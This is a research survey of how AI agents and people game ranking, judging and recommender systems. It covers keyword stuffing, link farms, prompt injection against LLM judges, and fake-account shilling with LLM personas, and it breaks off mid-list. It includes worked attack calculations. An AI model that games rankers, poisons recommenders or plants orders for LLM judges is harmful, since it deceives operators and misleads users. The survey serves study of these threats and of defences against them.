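# How one AI system can game the objective of another

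## What it means to game another system's objective

Software that ranks, scores or prices things makes many decisions for online services, such as which product a shop lists first, which payment a bank blocks and what mark an essay gets. The people and programs it judges can learn what gets a better result. Suppose a company tells an AI agent, a system that takes actions over many steps towards a goal, to sell its kettle in an online shop. The agent finds that the titles of the kettles listed first repeat the words shoppers type, so it rewrites its own kettle's title to match. The kettle moves up the list, although only its title has changed.

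The shop's ranking software is a deployed optimizer, a system in live use that ranks, scores, prices or selects to do well on some objective. Its objective is usually learned, meaning that the shop has trained it to predict or raise a score such as expected clicks. Clicks are a measurable proxy for what the shop wants, which is useful products and satisfied buyers. An agent games the optimizer when it raises its own score through inputs the system accepts, without the quality the score is meant to track.

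Mordo, Dekel and colleagues (2025), in *RLRF*, built a text version of this situation. Five language-model agents began each game with the same short document and rewrote it over 30 rounds, trying to rank first for a search query. After each round they saw only how a hidden ranker had ordered the documents. The researchers had trained one agent beforehand on pairs of documents that the ranker had put at the top and the bottom. That agent won 60% of rounds against agents built on other models, while the best untrained rival won 11%. Part of the lead was legitimate, however, because the trained agent's documents were also significantly more relevant to the query in the first round. Whether a rewrite counts as gaming depends on how it changed the document's quality, which can't be determined from the ranking alone.

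*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) calls the wider field "multi-agent security". It covers threats that arise when AI agents interact, whether they exchange messages or only act on a shared environment such as a market or a social network.

### Why a proxy fails once someone aims at it

A shop trusts clicks because, in its past records, people were often happy with the products they clicked. Those records come from a time when few sellers were shaping their listings around the ranker. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes several ways in which optimizing a proxy can break its link to the goal. Some don't involve an opponent. A shop that picks the most-clicked products partly selects for luck, and a shop that pushes a measure to extremes may find that the old relationship no longer holds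 there. In adversarial Goodhart, an agent with different goals breaks the link, knowing that the operator will select on the proxy.

In their simplest model, the operator's measure is M = G + X, where G is the operator's goal and X is everything else that moves the measure. The agent has its own goal, A, and after seeing how the operator measures, it favours cases in which A × X is high. This rule helps the agent because the operator keeps only the cases with high M. In those cases X is mostly positive, so a high A × X goes with a high A. The rule would look useless over all possible cases, because A × X is uncorrelated with A if X averages zero and is independent of A.

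In the shop, X might be wording that draws clicks regardless of what the product is worth, and A might be the seller's profit. The seller prepares listings that are both profitable and worded to draw clicks, and the shop's selection promotes them. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) calls the agent's choice of measure "purely parasitic" because it would gain the agent nothing if the operator were not selecting.

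In 2022, researchers regarded this as a future problem for language models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, a study of what happens when a model is trained hard to maximize a learned score, set adversarial Goodhart aside because its models were too weak for adversarial strategies. It warned that later systems might be capable of them. The agents that Mordo and colleagues trained three years later had fewer than ten billion parameters, which is small for a language model. They did not need an explicit theory of the ranker, because rank order was enough of a training signal.

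### Gaming and breaking in

An agent can also raise its score by changing the scoring software or stealing the answer key. This is intrusion, which includes breaking the software of a benchmark that is testing the agent. Manheim calls it "goal co-option", where an opponent controls the system that the victim runs on or relies on, and lists it separately from feeding the victim false or selected evidence. The US standards agency similarly limits its taxonomy to attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning, and leaves attacks on the underlying platforms to ordinary cybersecurity (NIST, 2025).

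Gaming and intrusion call for different remedies. An operator can respond to an intrusion by patching the software or tightening access control. With gaming, there may be no software fault to patch, because the ranker computed the score it was built to compute from inputs it was built to accept. The operator then has to change the objective, the inputs, or how hard those inputs are to produce.

Whether an act is gaming or intrusion does not depend on whether it is legal. Manheim's examples include the energy company Enron, which legally manipulated electricity prices by timing its planned maintenance, and traders who illegally post orders they mean to cancel. Both are gaming in the sense used here because they used channels open to any participant.

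Prompt injection lies between gaming and intrusion. An attacker places text in material that a language model reads, so that the model treats the text as an instruction. An LLM judge, for example, is a large language model used to score or compare texts, answers or candidates. If the judge is comparing products, writing a description in a style it happens to rate highly is gaming. A description that contains an order to the judge enters through the same open channel, but if it works, the judge carries out the order instead of comparing products. *LocalAlign* (2026) describes the attacker's aim as replacing the intended task with any objective the attacker chooses. The effect resembles taking control of a machine, although the attacker has not touched its code.

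*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) traces prompt injection to sending commands and data through the same channel. Databases had the same fault in the 2000s, when attackers could type part of a database command into a web form and have the database execute it. Programmers solved this "SQL injection" by fixing the structure of each query before inserting the user's text. That works because SQL has a grammar that lets a parser tell code from data. Ordinary language has no such separation, and models tend to follow instructions wherever they appear. A designer therefore cannot reliably distinguish a persuasive description from a command, and some texts will be hard to classify as one or the other.

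### Evasion, poisoning and the attacker's loop

Evasion means shaping an input so that a trained system misjudges it. Poisoning means feeding a system false data or behaviour that it will learn from. NIST dates early demonstrations of evasion to 2004, against spam filters, and the first poisoning attacks to 2006, against software that learned to recognise computer worms.

Rewriting the kettle's title is evasion, while sending the shop false visits that it will later train on is poisoning. One act can be both, since a false review may raise today's score and also enter next month's training data. The effects of poisoning can last after the attacker stops, because the system keeps what it learned until someone retrains it on cleaner data. The attacker does not always have to fabricate data. Manheim points out that a seller can distort a rating system by discouraging reviews from the customers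 likely to be least satisfied.

In either channel, the attacker repeatedly probes the system with varied inputs, guesses the rule behind the responses, acts on the guess, measures the result and revises. Security researchers call an attacker adaptive if it changes its method after seeing how the target or its defence responds.

People did this before machines did. *CSP* (2025) reports that in the earliest controlled ranking contests, students copied whichever documents had ranked highest in previous rounds. *A Multi-Agent Perspective on Modern Information Retrieval* (2025) describes the same strategy, "mimicking the winner", in contests where language models wrote the documents.

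Top-ranked documents alone are a fairly poor guide to what a hidden ranker rewards. In *White Hat Search Engine Optimization using Large Language Models*, Bardas, Mordo and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to edit documents for a hidden ranker and compared several ways of showing the model past results. Prompts that contained only top-ranked documents did worst, while those that gave pairs of documents with the higher one marked, or whole ranked lists, did best. A plausible reason is that comparing documents lets the model rule out the features they share, since these can't explain the difference in rank.

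An attacker can do all of this with black-box access, seeing only a system's outputs and not its code, weights or training data. How much the attacker can learn depends on the output. NIST distinguishes systems that return a confidence score from those that return only a final decision. An attacker can use a score to estimate what change would raise it, but without one has to search for the point where the decision flips. Recent methods typically evade a classifier with fewer than 1,000 queries.

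An attacker that cannot query the target freely can practise on a substitute. Mordo and colleagues tested this by training an agent on one ranker and entering it in contests judged by another. An agent trained on Contriever won 44% to 58% of rounds under three other rankers. One trained on E5 won only 27% to 29%, and in one of its three tests it was not significantly ahead of its best rival. Keeping a ranker secret therefore gives some protection, but how much depends on which substitute the attacker chooses.

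### A worked example

Suppose a shop gives each listing a score of 0.7 × keyword match + 0.3 × past clicks, with both features on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent knows the two features but not their weights, and it sees only its listing's position on the page. Its listing competes with five others, whose hidden scores are 0.70, 0.62, 0.58, 0.54 and 0.45. The agent tries one change at a time and undoes each before the next.

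| Trial | Keyword match | Past clicks | Hidden score | Visible position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 5th |
| More keyword match | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.64 | 2nd |
| More clicks | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.56 | 4th |

The two changes were the same size, started from the same score and were ranked against the same rivals. The change to keyword match ended higher on the page, so it must have added more to the score. The number of places gained is weak evidence by itself of how much the score rose, because it depends on how close together the rivals' scores are.

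With two listings of its own, the agent can also estimate the ratio of the weights. It raises keyword match by 0.1 on one listing, which adds 0.07 to the score, and raises clicks on an otherwise identical listing until the two swap places. That happens at an increase of about 0.23, because 0.3 × 0.23 is roughly 0.07, so a point of keyword match is worth about 2.3 points of clicks. The agent can't learn the weights themselves from rank positions, since weights of 7 and 3 would produce the same order as 0.7 and 0.3, but it needs only the ratio to compare costs. If a point of clicks costs less than 1/2.3 of what a point of keyword match costs, raising clicks is the cheaper way to improve the score.

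Here the agent fills its listing's title with search terms. This raises the keyword match to 1.0 and the score to 0.85, which moves the listing to first place. More shoppers now see the product and some of them click, which raises its second feature as well. The clicks are genuine, but they come from listings stuffed with keywords, so the evasion also distorts the data the shop will use when it next retrains its ranker.

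A real ranker has many more features, and rivals also make changes while the agent experiments, so the agent would have to repeat its trials to separate its own effect from theirs. Formal models of exploitation cover the harder case of a target that keeps learning.

### Intent, and what an AI attacker changes

The shop sees an edited listing and a set of clicks, but not the instructions behind them. Some agents are told to manipulate, for example by posting false reviews. Others are given an ordinary goal, such as raising sales, that manipulation happens to serve.

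In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) tested an agent with an ordinary sales goal, although it was trying to influence AI shoppers rather than a shop's ranker. They gave a language model the sales shares of eight products in a mock shop and asked it to rewrite one product's description to appeal to those shoppers. A single rewrite raised the product's share by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on which model did the shopping. The share did not change significantly in three-quarters of the cases, and the average came largely from a few big gains. The researchers had told the agent not to invent features, a limit that a bare instruction to sell more would not include.

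Agents can also distort the data while acting honestly. In the same mock shop, GPT-4.1 favoured products in the leftmost column and Claude Sonnet 4 preferred the middle two, with price, ratings and everything else held equal. A shop that learned from these purchases would mistake a preference for certain page positions for demand. An update to a third model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reversed its preference from the bottom row to the top one, which would look like a sudden shift in taste. Manheim uses the term "accidental steering" for failures that agents cause jointly and without malice, and cites two simple pricing programs on Amazon that reacted to each other until a biology book cost tens of millions of dollars. Threatening to ban manipulators does not prevent cases like these, so the operator has to correct its own data.

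Human spammers and fraudsters have gamed deployed optimizers for decades, often by crude means. NIST describes a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate real sites to steal passwords. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, researchers found 100 evasive ones. Their makers had mostly cropped, masked or blurred images rather than computing an optimal disguise.

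The most obvious difference an AI attacker makes is that each attempt costs less. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) note in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that software is easy to duplicate, so the cost of training one system can be spread over millions of copies. This makes it cheaper for one party to secretly control many accounts, known as Sybil accounts, and to give each its own plausible text and behaviour.

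AI attackers may also learn faster. Manheim warns that differences in speed make exploitation worse, since older and slower systems stay in use while methods of attacking them accumulate. Contests run by Mordo and colleagues suggest that this advantage is limited when rivals can also adapt. Their trained agent had a clear lead from the first round, but the untrained agents had closed part of the gap by the thirtieth.

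Finally, an AI attacker's behaviour can look human. Bardas and colleagues entered their bots in a live contest against students who did not know they faced bots. Human annotators judged 91% of one bot's documents to be valid text, rather than keyword-stuffed or useless, compared with 73% of its student competitors' documents. A second bot scored lower than its student competitors, 82% against 93%. A filter for clumsy spam would probably have stopped few of either bot's entries, though the contest did not test whether people could identify the bots if they tried. Some targets may even favour an AI attacker's writing style, because rankers built on language models are biased towards text that language models wrote, according to *A Multi-Agent Perspective on Modern Information Retrieval*.

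## Search ranking and web spam since the 1990s

Web search engines were among the first deployed optimizers that people gamed on a large scale. They order pages by estimating each page's relevance to the query and its general importance (*A Survey on Adversarial Information Retrieval on the Web*, 2019). Each estimate rests on a proxy that engineers believed page owners could not easily fake. Spammers repeatedly found easy ways to fake it, and the engineers then had to repair the ranker.

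### From keywords to links

Early search engines relied heavily on matching words. A page that often used the words of a query was probably about that subject, as long as its author was writing for readers. But repeating a word is easy, and page owners began filling their pages with popular search terms, a practice known as keyword stuffing. *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank* (Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen, 2004) describes a pornography site whose owner adds thousands of keywords to the home page in text that visitors can't see. An engine that indexes those words will return the site to people searching for other things. Many engines also gave extra weight to words in a site's address, so spammers set up thousands of addresses made of product names, all leading to the same machine.

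Links seemed harder to fake because they normally come from other people's pages. In 1998, the year they founded Google, Larry Page and Sergey Brin proposed PageRank with two colleagues. It scores a page by the links pointing to it, and gives more weight to links from pages that themselves score highly. *The PageRank Citation Ranking* (1998) presents the score as a measure of the human interest and attention a page receives. According to Gyöngyi and colleagues, people at first considered PageRank highly resistant to spam, because it depends on the structure of the whole web and small local changes have little effect on it.

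The PageRank of a page p is:

PR(p) = (1 − d)/N + d × Σ PR(q)/L(q)

Here N is the number of pages on the web, the sum runs over every page q that links to p, and L(q) is the number of links on page q. Each page splits the score it passes on equally among the pages it links to. The damping factor d, usually 0.85, is the fraction of its score that a page passes on through its links. The formula describes a web surfer who follows a random link 85% of the time and otherwise jumps to a random page. A page's score is the long-run share of time the surfer spends there.

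The random jumps give every page a score of at least (1 − d)/N, even if no other page links to it. This minimum, called b below, is tiny, but a page can pass most of it on through its links.

### How a link farm raises a score

A link farm is a group of pages that a spammer builds to raise the score of one target page. Suppose that k farm pages each link only to the target, that the target links back to all of them, and that nobody else links to any of these pages. If s is the score of each farm page and t is the score of the target, then:

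s = b + dt/k

t = b + dks

Each farm page gets an equal share of what the target passes on, and the target gets everything the farm pages pass on. Putting the first equation into the second gives t = b + dkb + d²t, and therefore:

t = b(1 + dk)/(1 − d²)

With d = 0.85 and k = 1,000, the target scores 851b/0.2775, or about 3,067b. If the target did not link back to the farm pages, it would score only 851b. The return links help because the farm pages pass part of the score they receive from the target back to it.

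The farm concentrates score on the target without creating any overall. Its 1,001 pages average 1/N each, as they would if score were spread evenly over the web, although the target alone holds 46% of their total. The spammer has in effect collected the minimum scores of 1,000 worthless pages. PageRank counted a link as evidence that somebody else valued a page, but it also gave anyone who made a new page some score to pass on.

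Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina proved in *Link Spam Alliances* (2005) that no other arrangement of the same number of farm pages gives the target a higher score. They also found that spammers could gain by cooperating. If the owners of two 1,000-page farms link their targets to each other and remove the links back to the farm pages, the formula gives each target about 5,673b. The score then circulates between the two targets, and none of it goes back to the farm pages, which the spammers don't need anyone to find. Spammers already used such structures widely. The cost of registering domains, hosting pages and maintaining them limited the size of a farm.

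### Spreading trust from vetted pages

TrustRank, which Gyöngyi and colleagues proposed in 2004, removes the minimum score that made link farms work. It relies on the observation that good pages seldom link to bad ones. A human expert picks a set of reputable sites, called seeds, and the algorithm divides the starting score among them alone. Links then spread the score as in PageRank, with the score weakening with distance from the seeds.

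For the farm above, b becomes zero. The equation for the target is then t = d²t, whose only solution is t = 0, however many pages the spammer adds. The farm can gain only if a trusted page outside it links in. If the outside pages have trust λ to send to the target, the target's score is dλ/(1 − d²), or about 3.06λ. This score doesn't depend on the number of farm pages, so a farm of 1,000 pages does no better than one page that exchanges links with the target.

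Gyöngyi and colleagues tried this on 31 million sites that the search engine AltaVista had indexed by August 2003. To find candidate seeds, they looked for sites from which a surfer could reach many others. Spammers had distorted this measure too, by copying the entire Open Directory, a large catalogue of websites, onto their own sites, so the researchers discarded any candidate that no major web directory listed. Gyöngyi then checked 1,250 sites by hand and accepted 178, all with a clearly identifiable owner such as a government body, a university or a company.

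The researchers tested the result on 748 other sites, grouped by score. Almost 20% of the sites in the second-highest PageRank group were spam, while the top five TrustRank groups contained virtually none. Gyöngyi also decided which of the test sites were spam, after watching how experts at search companies did it, so the test was not fully independent.

TrustRank was less useful further down the ranking. An honest site that no trusted site links to, directly or through others, scores zero, just like an isolated link farm. More than 13 million of the 31 million sites had no inbound links. *Graph Ranking and the Cost of Sybil Defense* (2018) treats this as a general problem for rankers and proposes judging them on spam resistance, which compares what a spammer spends with what the spammer gains, and on distortion, the inaccuracy of the ranking itself.

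When a ranker uses trust, spammers look for links from reputable sites. Gyöngyi and colleagues describe spammers who post links on unmoderated message boards, and others who publish something useful, such as copies of software manuals, on pages with hidden links to spam, so that honest sites will link to those pages. Google's current spam policies also forbid buying links, and buying a former school's lapsed domain to host casino pages, which may inherit links that the school earned honestly. The main achievement of trust-based ranking is that each of these methods takes more money or effort than adding another page to a link farm.

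Search companies also employed people to look for spam, but this was slow and expensive. Meanwhile, researchers used labelled examples to train software to recognise the statistical signs of spam. Google says it now detects violations with automated systems and, where needed, human review. Google also added machine learning to the ranking itself. *The enshittification of online search?* (2025) traces this change from RankBrain in 2015, which helped Google interpret unfamiliar queries, to BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 and later built into its search.

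### When the authors are language models

Many modern engines use dense retrieval, which turns a query and a page into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and compares the lists. Under such a ranker, an author gains less from repeating keywords and more from writing fluent text that fits what the searcher wants. Producing that text for thousands of queries used to require many writers, but language models can now do it cheaply.

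Researchers study the effects in ranking competitions like those described earlier, where they control the ranker and can see every change. Losing authors in these contests, both human and AI, tend to mimic the winner. *CSP* describes how to detect this by comparing the words in each document, giving more weight to rarer ones. If the runner-up is copying the winner, their documents should become more similar over time. *A Multi-Agent Perspective on Modern Information Retrieval* reports that mimicry makes the whole collection less diverse. A searcher might then find the same content in every result, even if each result is relevant.

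Mordo and colleagues trained an AI author with a method they call reinforcement learning from ranker feedback (RLRF), and compared two ways of producing the training data. In the static version, a language model wrote a document for each of 450 queries and five variants of it. The ranker ordered the variants, and the best and worst formed a training pair. In the dynamic version, five copies of the model competed on each query for 30 rounds, and the top and bottom documents of each round formed a pair. Training made the model more likely to write the preferred document in each pair and less likely to write the other. The researchers tested the agents on 50 new queries.

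The dynamic version produced an agent that won 60% of rounds against rivals built on other models, while the static version's agent won 29%. With five competitors, an agent would win 20% by chance. Mordo and colleagues conclude that an author has to learn how rivals behave as well as what the ranker prefers. However, the dynamic version also produces a pair for every round rather than one per query, so the extra data may explain some of the difference.

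The 60% figure was also the best of several results. It came from an agent built on Mistral, the weakest of the four models before training. The same dynamic method gave agents built on Gemma and Qwen win rates of 34% and 33% against mixed rivals. An agent built on Llama won 24%, no more than its best untrained rival. Training on a ranker's feedback can therefore make a weak model a strong competitor, but the gain depends heavily on the model.

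The trained agent won while staying closer to its source text than the untrained agents did in most rounds. The researchers measured this by using another model to check what share of each document's sentences followed from the original. By the end of the contest, all the agents had moved towards similar, highly relevant documents, so in this setting competition for rank pushed them towards something a searcher would want.

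### What repeated adaptation does to quality

Relevance is only part of quality, since a page can be on topic and still be incomplete or wrong. *CHASE* (Gao, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a ranker's preferences remain a good guide to quality when many authors keep adapting to them. It used documents from six domains (retail, video games, books, news, debate and general web questions), with 20 queries per domain and five to ten documents per query.

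In each of 20 rounds, the same unchanged language model ranked the documents for each query. A simple statistical model then compared the top 10% with the rest on 25 features, such as length, readability and citation density, and picked the five that best distinguished the top group. A second language model rewrote some of the lower-ranked documents, about 29% per round on average, to bring those five features closer to the top group's average. Its instructions were to preserve factual claims and invent nothing.

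A third language model, from a different company than the other two, scored the documents for accuracy, completeness and usefulness. Gao and colleagues then calculated the correlation between a document's quality and how closely it matched the winners' features. A correlation of 1 would mean the closest matches were always the best documents, and 0 would mean no consistent relationship.

The correlation fell in all six domains, by an average of 0.068, with drops ranging from 0.018 for books to 0.107 for web questions. To check whether rewriting alone caused the drop, the researchers repeated the experiment in three domains with randomly chosen features as the targets.

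| Domain | Correlation at start | After 20 rounds | Change | Change with random targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 0.110 | 0.063 | −0.047 | +0.001 |
| Debate | 0.104 | 0.039 | −0.065 | +0.014 |
| News | 0.164 | 0.060 | −0.104 | −0.036 |

Retail is the cleanest comparison, because the correlation in the random version started at a similar level, 0.096, and barely changed. The random version in debate is less informative, because its correlation started at only 0.009 and had little room to fall. In news, the random version also declined, which suggests that rewriting by itself caused part of the fall.

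Average document quality hardly changed in several domains and rose in retail, and the documents did not generally get worse. The winning features were only slightly useful as a sign of quality from the beginning, and they became less useful as the documents were rewritten, even in retail.

The domains also changed in different ways. In retail, a small set of structural features increasingly distinguished the winners. In news, one or a few features came to dominate, while in debate the winning features and the rankings were less stable. An operator could not assume that a remedy that worked in one domain would work in another.

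Gao and colleagues confirmed that rank mattered for visibility. When they asked the ranking model to write answers with sources, a document it cited had outranked one it did not cite about 85% of the time. However, the simulated authors received clearer information about the ranker than real authors would, and they did not anticipate what their rivals would do. Real search engines also retrain their rankers and observe how users behave, so the experiment is closest to what might happen between two updates of a ranker. The quality scores also came mainly from a language model, although they correlated moderately (0.58) with human ratings on a sample.

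### Google's rules for AI content and borrowed reputation

In 2024, Google responded to mass-produced text with a rule against scaled content abuse, which means creating many pages mainly to manipulate search rankings. The pages typically contain unoriginal content of little value, and the rule applies "no matter how it's created". Google's examples include using generative AI to produce pages that add nothing for users and stitching together text from other websites. Google therefore doesn't have to prove that a machine wrote a page, but it still has to judge the purpose of the pages, which is not visible in the text.

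The rule also depends on scale. In the CHASE experiment, an automated check of 3,472 rewrites found invented material in only 3.4% of them. A site owner who rewrote one accurate page in this way would probably not break the rule. But if thousands of owners did so independently, a high ranking could become a less reliable sign of quality.

In May 2026 Google extended its definition of spam to include attempts to manipulate the AI-generated answers in its search results. Such answers let spammers reach the public without anyone visiting their pages, as *GEOHunter* (2026) notes in its study of a network built for this purpose.

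Google generally presumes that a new page matches the quality of the other pages on its site. This helps it rank pages that nobody has linked to yet, but it also gives companies a reason to place weak content on reputable sites. For example, a casino advertiser might pay a respected medical site to host a page of casino recommendations. Google introduced a policy against this in March 2024 and enforced it through manual actions, in which staff demote the hosted pages.

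News publishers often earn money from pages they produce with commercial partners, and the European Commission became concerned that Google was demoting publishers for this. It opened an investigation under the Digital Markets Act, an EU law on large platforms, according to SCL's *European Commission launches investigation into potential Digital Markets Act breach by Google*. After talks with the Commission, Google changed how it enforces its site reputation policy, effective August 30, 2026, according to its *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026). Manual actions under the policy no longer affect search results in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein). Google may instead treat the section containing partner pages as separate from the rest of the site, so that over time it ranks on its own merits. The change was meant to settle the investigation, which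 could have led to a fine, according to a Reuters report cited in The Next Web's *Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday*.

Critics of the change see it as a loss for searchers. *Google’s Spam Policy Change Shows the Costs of DMA Compliance* (2026), from the US technology think tank ITIF, presents it as a cost of the European law. Google also said that an overly broad reading of the law could prevent it from dealing with real threats to its results. Yet the European method has the advantage that it corrects the presumption spammers were exploiting and does not require a penalty for the publisher. Its weakness is delay, since Google says that a separated section does not immediately lose the main site's ranking signals. An advertiser with a short campaign could therefore profit before the ranker adjusts.

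### Whether the defences have kept up

TrustRank is good evidence that a repair can defeat a particular exploit. It is harder to establish whether all the repairs together have preserved the quality of search results. *Is Google Getting Worse?* (Janek Bevendorff and colleagues, 2024) followed product-review searches on Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo for a year. The researchers found that higher-ranked pages tended to be more heavily optimized and showed signs of poorer writing, and that the engines' updates reduced spam only temporarily. Product reviews attract spammers because a site can earn a commission on each sale, so the problem is probably worst in these searches.

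*Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (2025) examined the warnings Google shows above low-quality results, and repeated the same queries over several months. On average, only 35.7% of the links a query returned in October 2023 still appeared in March 2024. Google completed three core updates and two spam updates during the study, but the average quality of the sites it returned did not change much. The updates may have had little effect, or they may have offset a growing amount of spam. Outsiders can't tell which, because they can't see what Google would have returned without the updates.

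Optimizing pages for search ranking is now normal. *Misinformation Resilient Search Rankings with Webgraph-based Interventions* (2024) cites a study that classed 58% of more than 250,000 search results as certainly optimized. This figure does not measure harm, because search engines allow and even encourage many optimization practices.

Defenders have some lasting advantages. A search company can see links across the whole web, change its ranker without warning and control what spammers learn from it. Google's policies prohibit using automated searches to check rankings, and the company may have begun to mislead software that does so. *User First Intelligence* (2026) cites trade press reports that Google began sending altered results in September 2026 to software it suspected of tracking rankings. The alterations affected 8% of one tracker's pages, while Ahrefs, which sells search data, put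 the share at 5% to 20% depending on the provider.

False results of this kind would make a ranker harder to game by introducing errors into the feedback that an AI author learns from. An author that sometimes sees a false order will learn more slowly or need more searches. But independent researchers use automated searches too, and if they received altered pages, they could find it harder to check whether the ranker's results are getting better or worse.

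## Fake users in recommender systems since 2002

A recommender system suggests products, videos or songs that users haven't asked for. It learns what to suggest from its users' ratings, clicks and purchases, so anyone who can open an account can add to its training data. *Practical Data Poisoning Attack against Next-Item Recommendation* (2020) points out that this openness makes it possible to manipulate recommendations, and that the possible profit gives people a reason to. A shilling attack uses fake user accounts to promote an item (a push attack) or demote one (a nuke attack). Both are forms of poisoning, because the system learns from the false ratings.

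### How two fake accounts change a prediction

Many recommenders use collaborative filtering, which assumes that people who agreed in the past will agree again. Suppose four customers of a shop have rated its products from 1 to 5, and the shop wants to predict how Ana would rate a kettle.

| Customer | Toaster | Blender | Kettle | Similarity to Ana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 1 | ? | |
| Ben | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1/2 |
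| Chloe | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Dev | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1/9 |

The similarity here is 1/(1 + D), where D is the total difference between a customer's ratings of the toaster and blender and Ana's. Ben differs from Ana by one point, and Dev by eight. The shop predicts Ana's rating by averaging the other customers' ratings of the kettle, weighted by similarity:

(1/2 × 2 + 1/2 × 1 + 1/9 × 5) / (1/2 + 1/2 + 1/9) = 1.85

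The shop would not recommend the kettle to Ana. The kettle's seller now opens two accounts and uses each to rate the toaster 5, the blender 1 and the kettle 5. Both accounts match Ana's ratings exactly, so each has a similarity of 1, and her predicted rating for the kettle rises to 3.88.

This attack works so well because the fake accounts copy Ana's ratings. A seller normally could not see those ratings and would have to guess them.

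| What the seller knows | Fake ratings of toaster, blender and kettle | Prediction for Ana |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | | 1.85 |
| The average of all ratings in the shop | 3, 3, 5 | 2.68 |
| The average rating of each product | 4, 2, 5 | 3.03 |
| Ana's own ratings | 5, 1, 5 | 3.88 |

The three attacks are simple versions of the random, average and perfect knowledge attacks that Burke, Mobasher and colleagues describe in *Identifying Attack Models for Secure Recommendation*. Real random and average attacks also vary the ratings from one fake account to the next.

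*LLM-Based User Simulation for Low-Knowledge Shilling Attacks on Recommender Systems* (Gu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes three kinds of item that a fake profile can contain. The target item is the one the attacker wants to promote or demote, in this case the kettle. Selected items make the profile resemble those of the users the attacker wants to reach. In a "bandwagon" attack, for example, they are popular products that many real users have also rated highly. Filler items, such as the toaster and blender here, make the rest of the profile look ordinary.

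### Hand-made profiles

O'Mahony, Hurley and Silvestre (2002), in *Promoting Recommendations*, presented an early attack on collaborative filtering. Two years later, Lam and Riedl (2004), in *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, compared random and average attacks on about a million ratings from MovieLens, a film recommendation site run by their research group. The data covered 7,463 users and 3,404 films. One of the two recommenders they attacked compared users with each other, using this formula:

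p(u,i) = r̄(u) + Σ w(u,v) × [r(v,i) − r̄(v)] / Σ |w(u,v)|

Here p(u,i) is the predicted rating of film i by user u, and r̄(u) is u's average rating. The sums run over the 20 most similar users v who have rated the film, and w(u,v) measures how closely the ratings of u and v rise and fall together. The formula subtracts each user's average because a 4 from a harsh critic is stronger praise than a 4 from someone who gives every film a 4.

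Lam and Riedl added between 25 and 100 fake users to promote 22 films. Adding 100 fake users built using each film's average rating raised the predictions for those films by 1.30 points on the five-point scale. Fake users built using only the overall average raised them by 0.83. A user's top 40 recommendations contained an average of 0.57 of the 22 films before the attack and about 11.5 after the stronger attack.

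The second recommender compared films instead of users, suggesting films with rating patterns similar to those of films a user already liked. It was much harder to manipulate. The same two attacks raised its predictions by 0.47 and 0.07 points, and every push attack got fewer than one target film, on average, into each user's top 40.

An operator who monitored only overall accuracy would probably have missed the attacks, since none raised the average prediction error by more than 0.023 points. But counting ratings would have exposed the fake users. Lam and Riedl, who were not trying to avoid detection, had each one rate every film in the system because the recommender gave less weight to similarities based on few shared films. Real users had rated 134 films on average, and a hundred fake users added about a third as many ratings as all the real users had made.

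Attackers had little trouble getting the knowledge they needed. MovieLens and other public sites displayed each film's average rating. O'Mahony, Hurley and Silvestre (2005), in *Recommender Systems*, found that attacks could succeed even when the attacker knew little about the ratings.

Recommender systems that compare items rather than users are also vulnerable. Burke and colleagues described a "consistency attack" on these systems, in which each fake user gives the target the same rating as items that the intended customers like, and varies their ratings of everything else. In a small worked example, this raised the similarity between the target and a customer's favourite item from −0.78 to 0.77. They assumed that the attacker knew what the customer liked, so the example does not show how easily a real attacker could exploit this weakness.

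### From ratings to visits and automated learning

*Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems* (Yang, Gong and Cai, 2017) tested attacks on live websites instead of stored data. Many sites recommend items that the same people tend to view, often under a heading such as "customers also viewed". An attacker can influence these lists without rating anything, by visiting a popular item and the target item together.

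Suppose a phone's page lists the three products that visitors most often view with it, and the third has 200 shared views. A seller whose phone case has no shared views can take third place by faking 201. A less popular phone might require only 20 fake views, but fewer customers would see the case on its page. The seller has to decide which pages to attack and how many fake visits to make to each. Yang and colleagues solved this as an optimization problem with a limited total number of visits, and demonstrated the attack on services including YouTube, eBay, Amazon, Yelp and LinkedIn.

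The attacker needs to know roughly how popular each item is, and sites often display this. One defence is to show a rounded figure, such as "2,000+ views" instead of 3,827, so that the attacker can't calculate the fewest visits the attack needs. Rounding makes the attack less efficient, but someone willing to make extra visits could still carry it out. The live tests gave more concrete evidence of the risk than experiments on old ratings had, because the attack worked on systems whose data and code the researchers could not see.

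In 2020, a method called PoisonRec automated the planning of these attacks with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and repeats those that earn a reward. The program controlled fake accounts and chose which items each would click. After the recommender learned from the clicks, the program received a higher reward the more often the target item appeared in recommendations. Over many attempts, it could find effective sequences of clicks without access to the recommender's algorithm or other users' data.

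PoisonRec did not need knowledge of its target, but it did need to see the result of each attempt, and that requirement may be just as hard to meet. Gu and colleagues note that attackers can rarely get such regular feedback. On a live platform, attackers would also have to wait for the recommender to update, and the operator might close their accounts in the meantime.

### Fake users with personas

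Gu and colleagues designed Agent4SR to need neither private data nor feedback about its success. It gives each fake account to an agent based on a language model, which uses its general knowledge of people and products to behave like a plausible customer. The attack has four main steps:

1. **Invent a persona.** The language model reads the target's title and category and describes a person who would like it, including their age, job, interests and reviewing habits. A second prompt asks whether this person would really prefer the target, and the model starts again if the answer is no. It then picks a varied set of personas from a larger pool.
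2. **Rate the target.** In a push attack, each agent gives the target the highest rating and a positive review.
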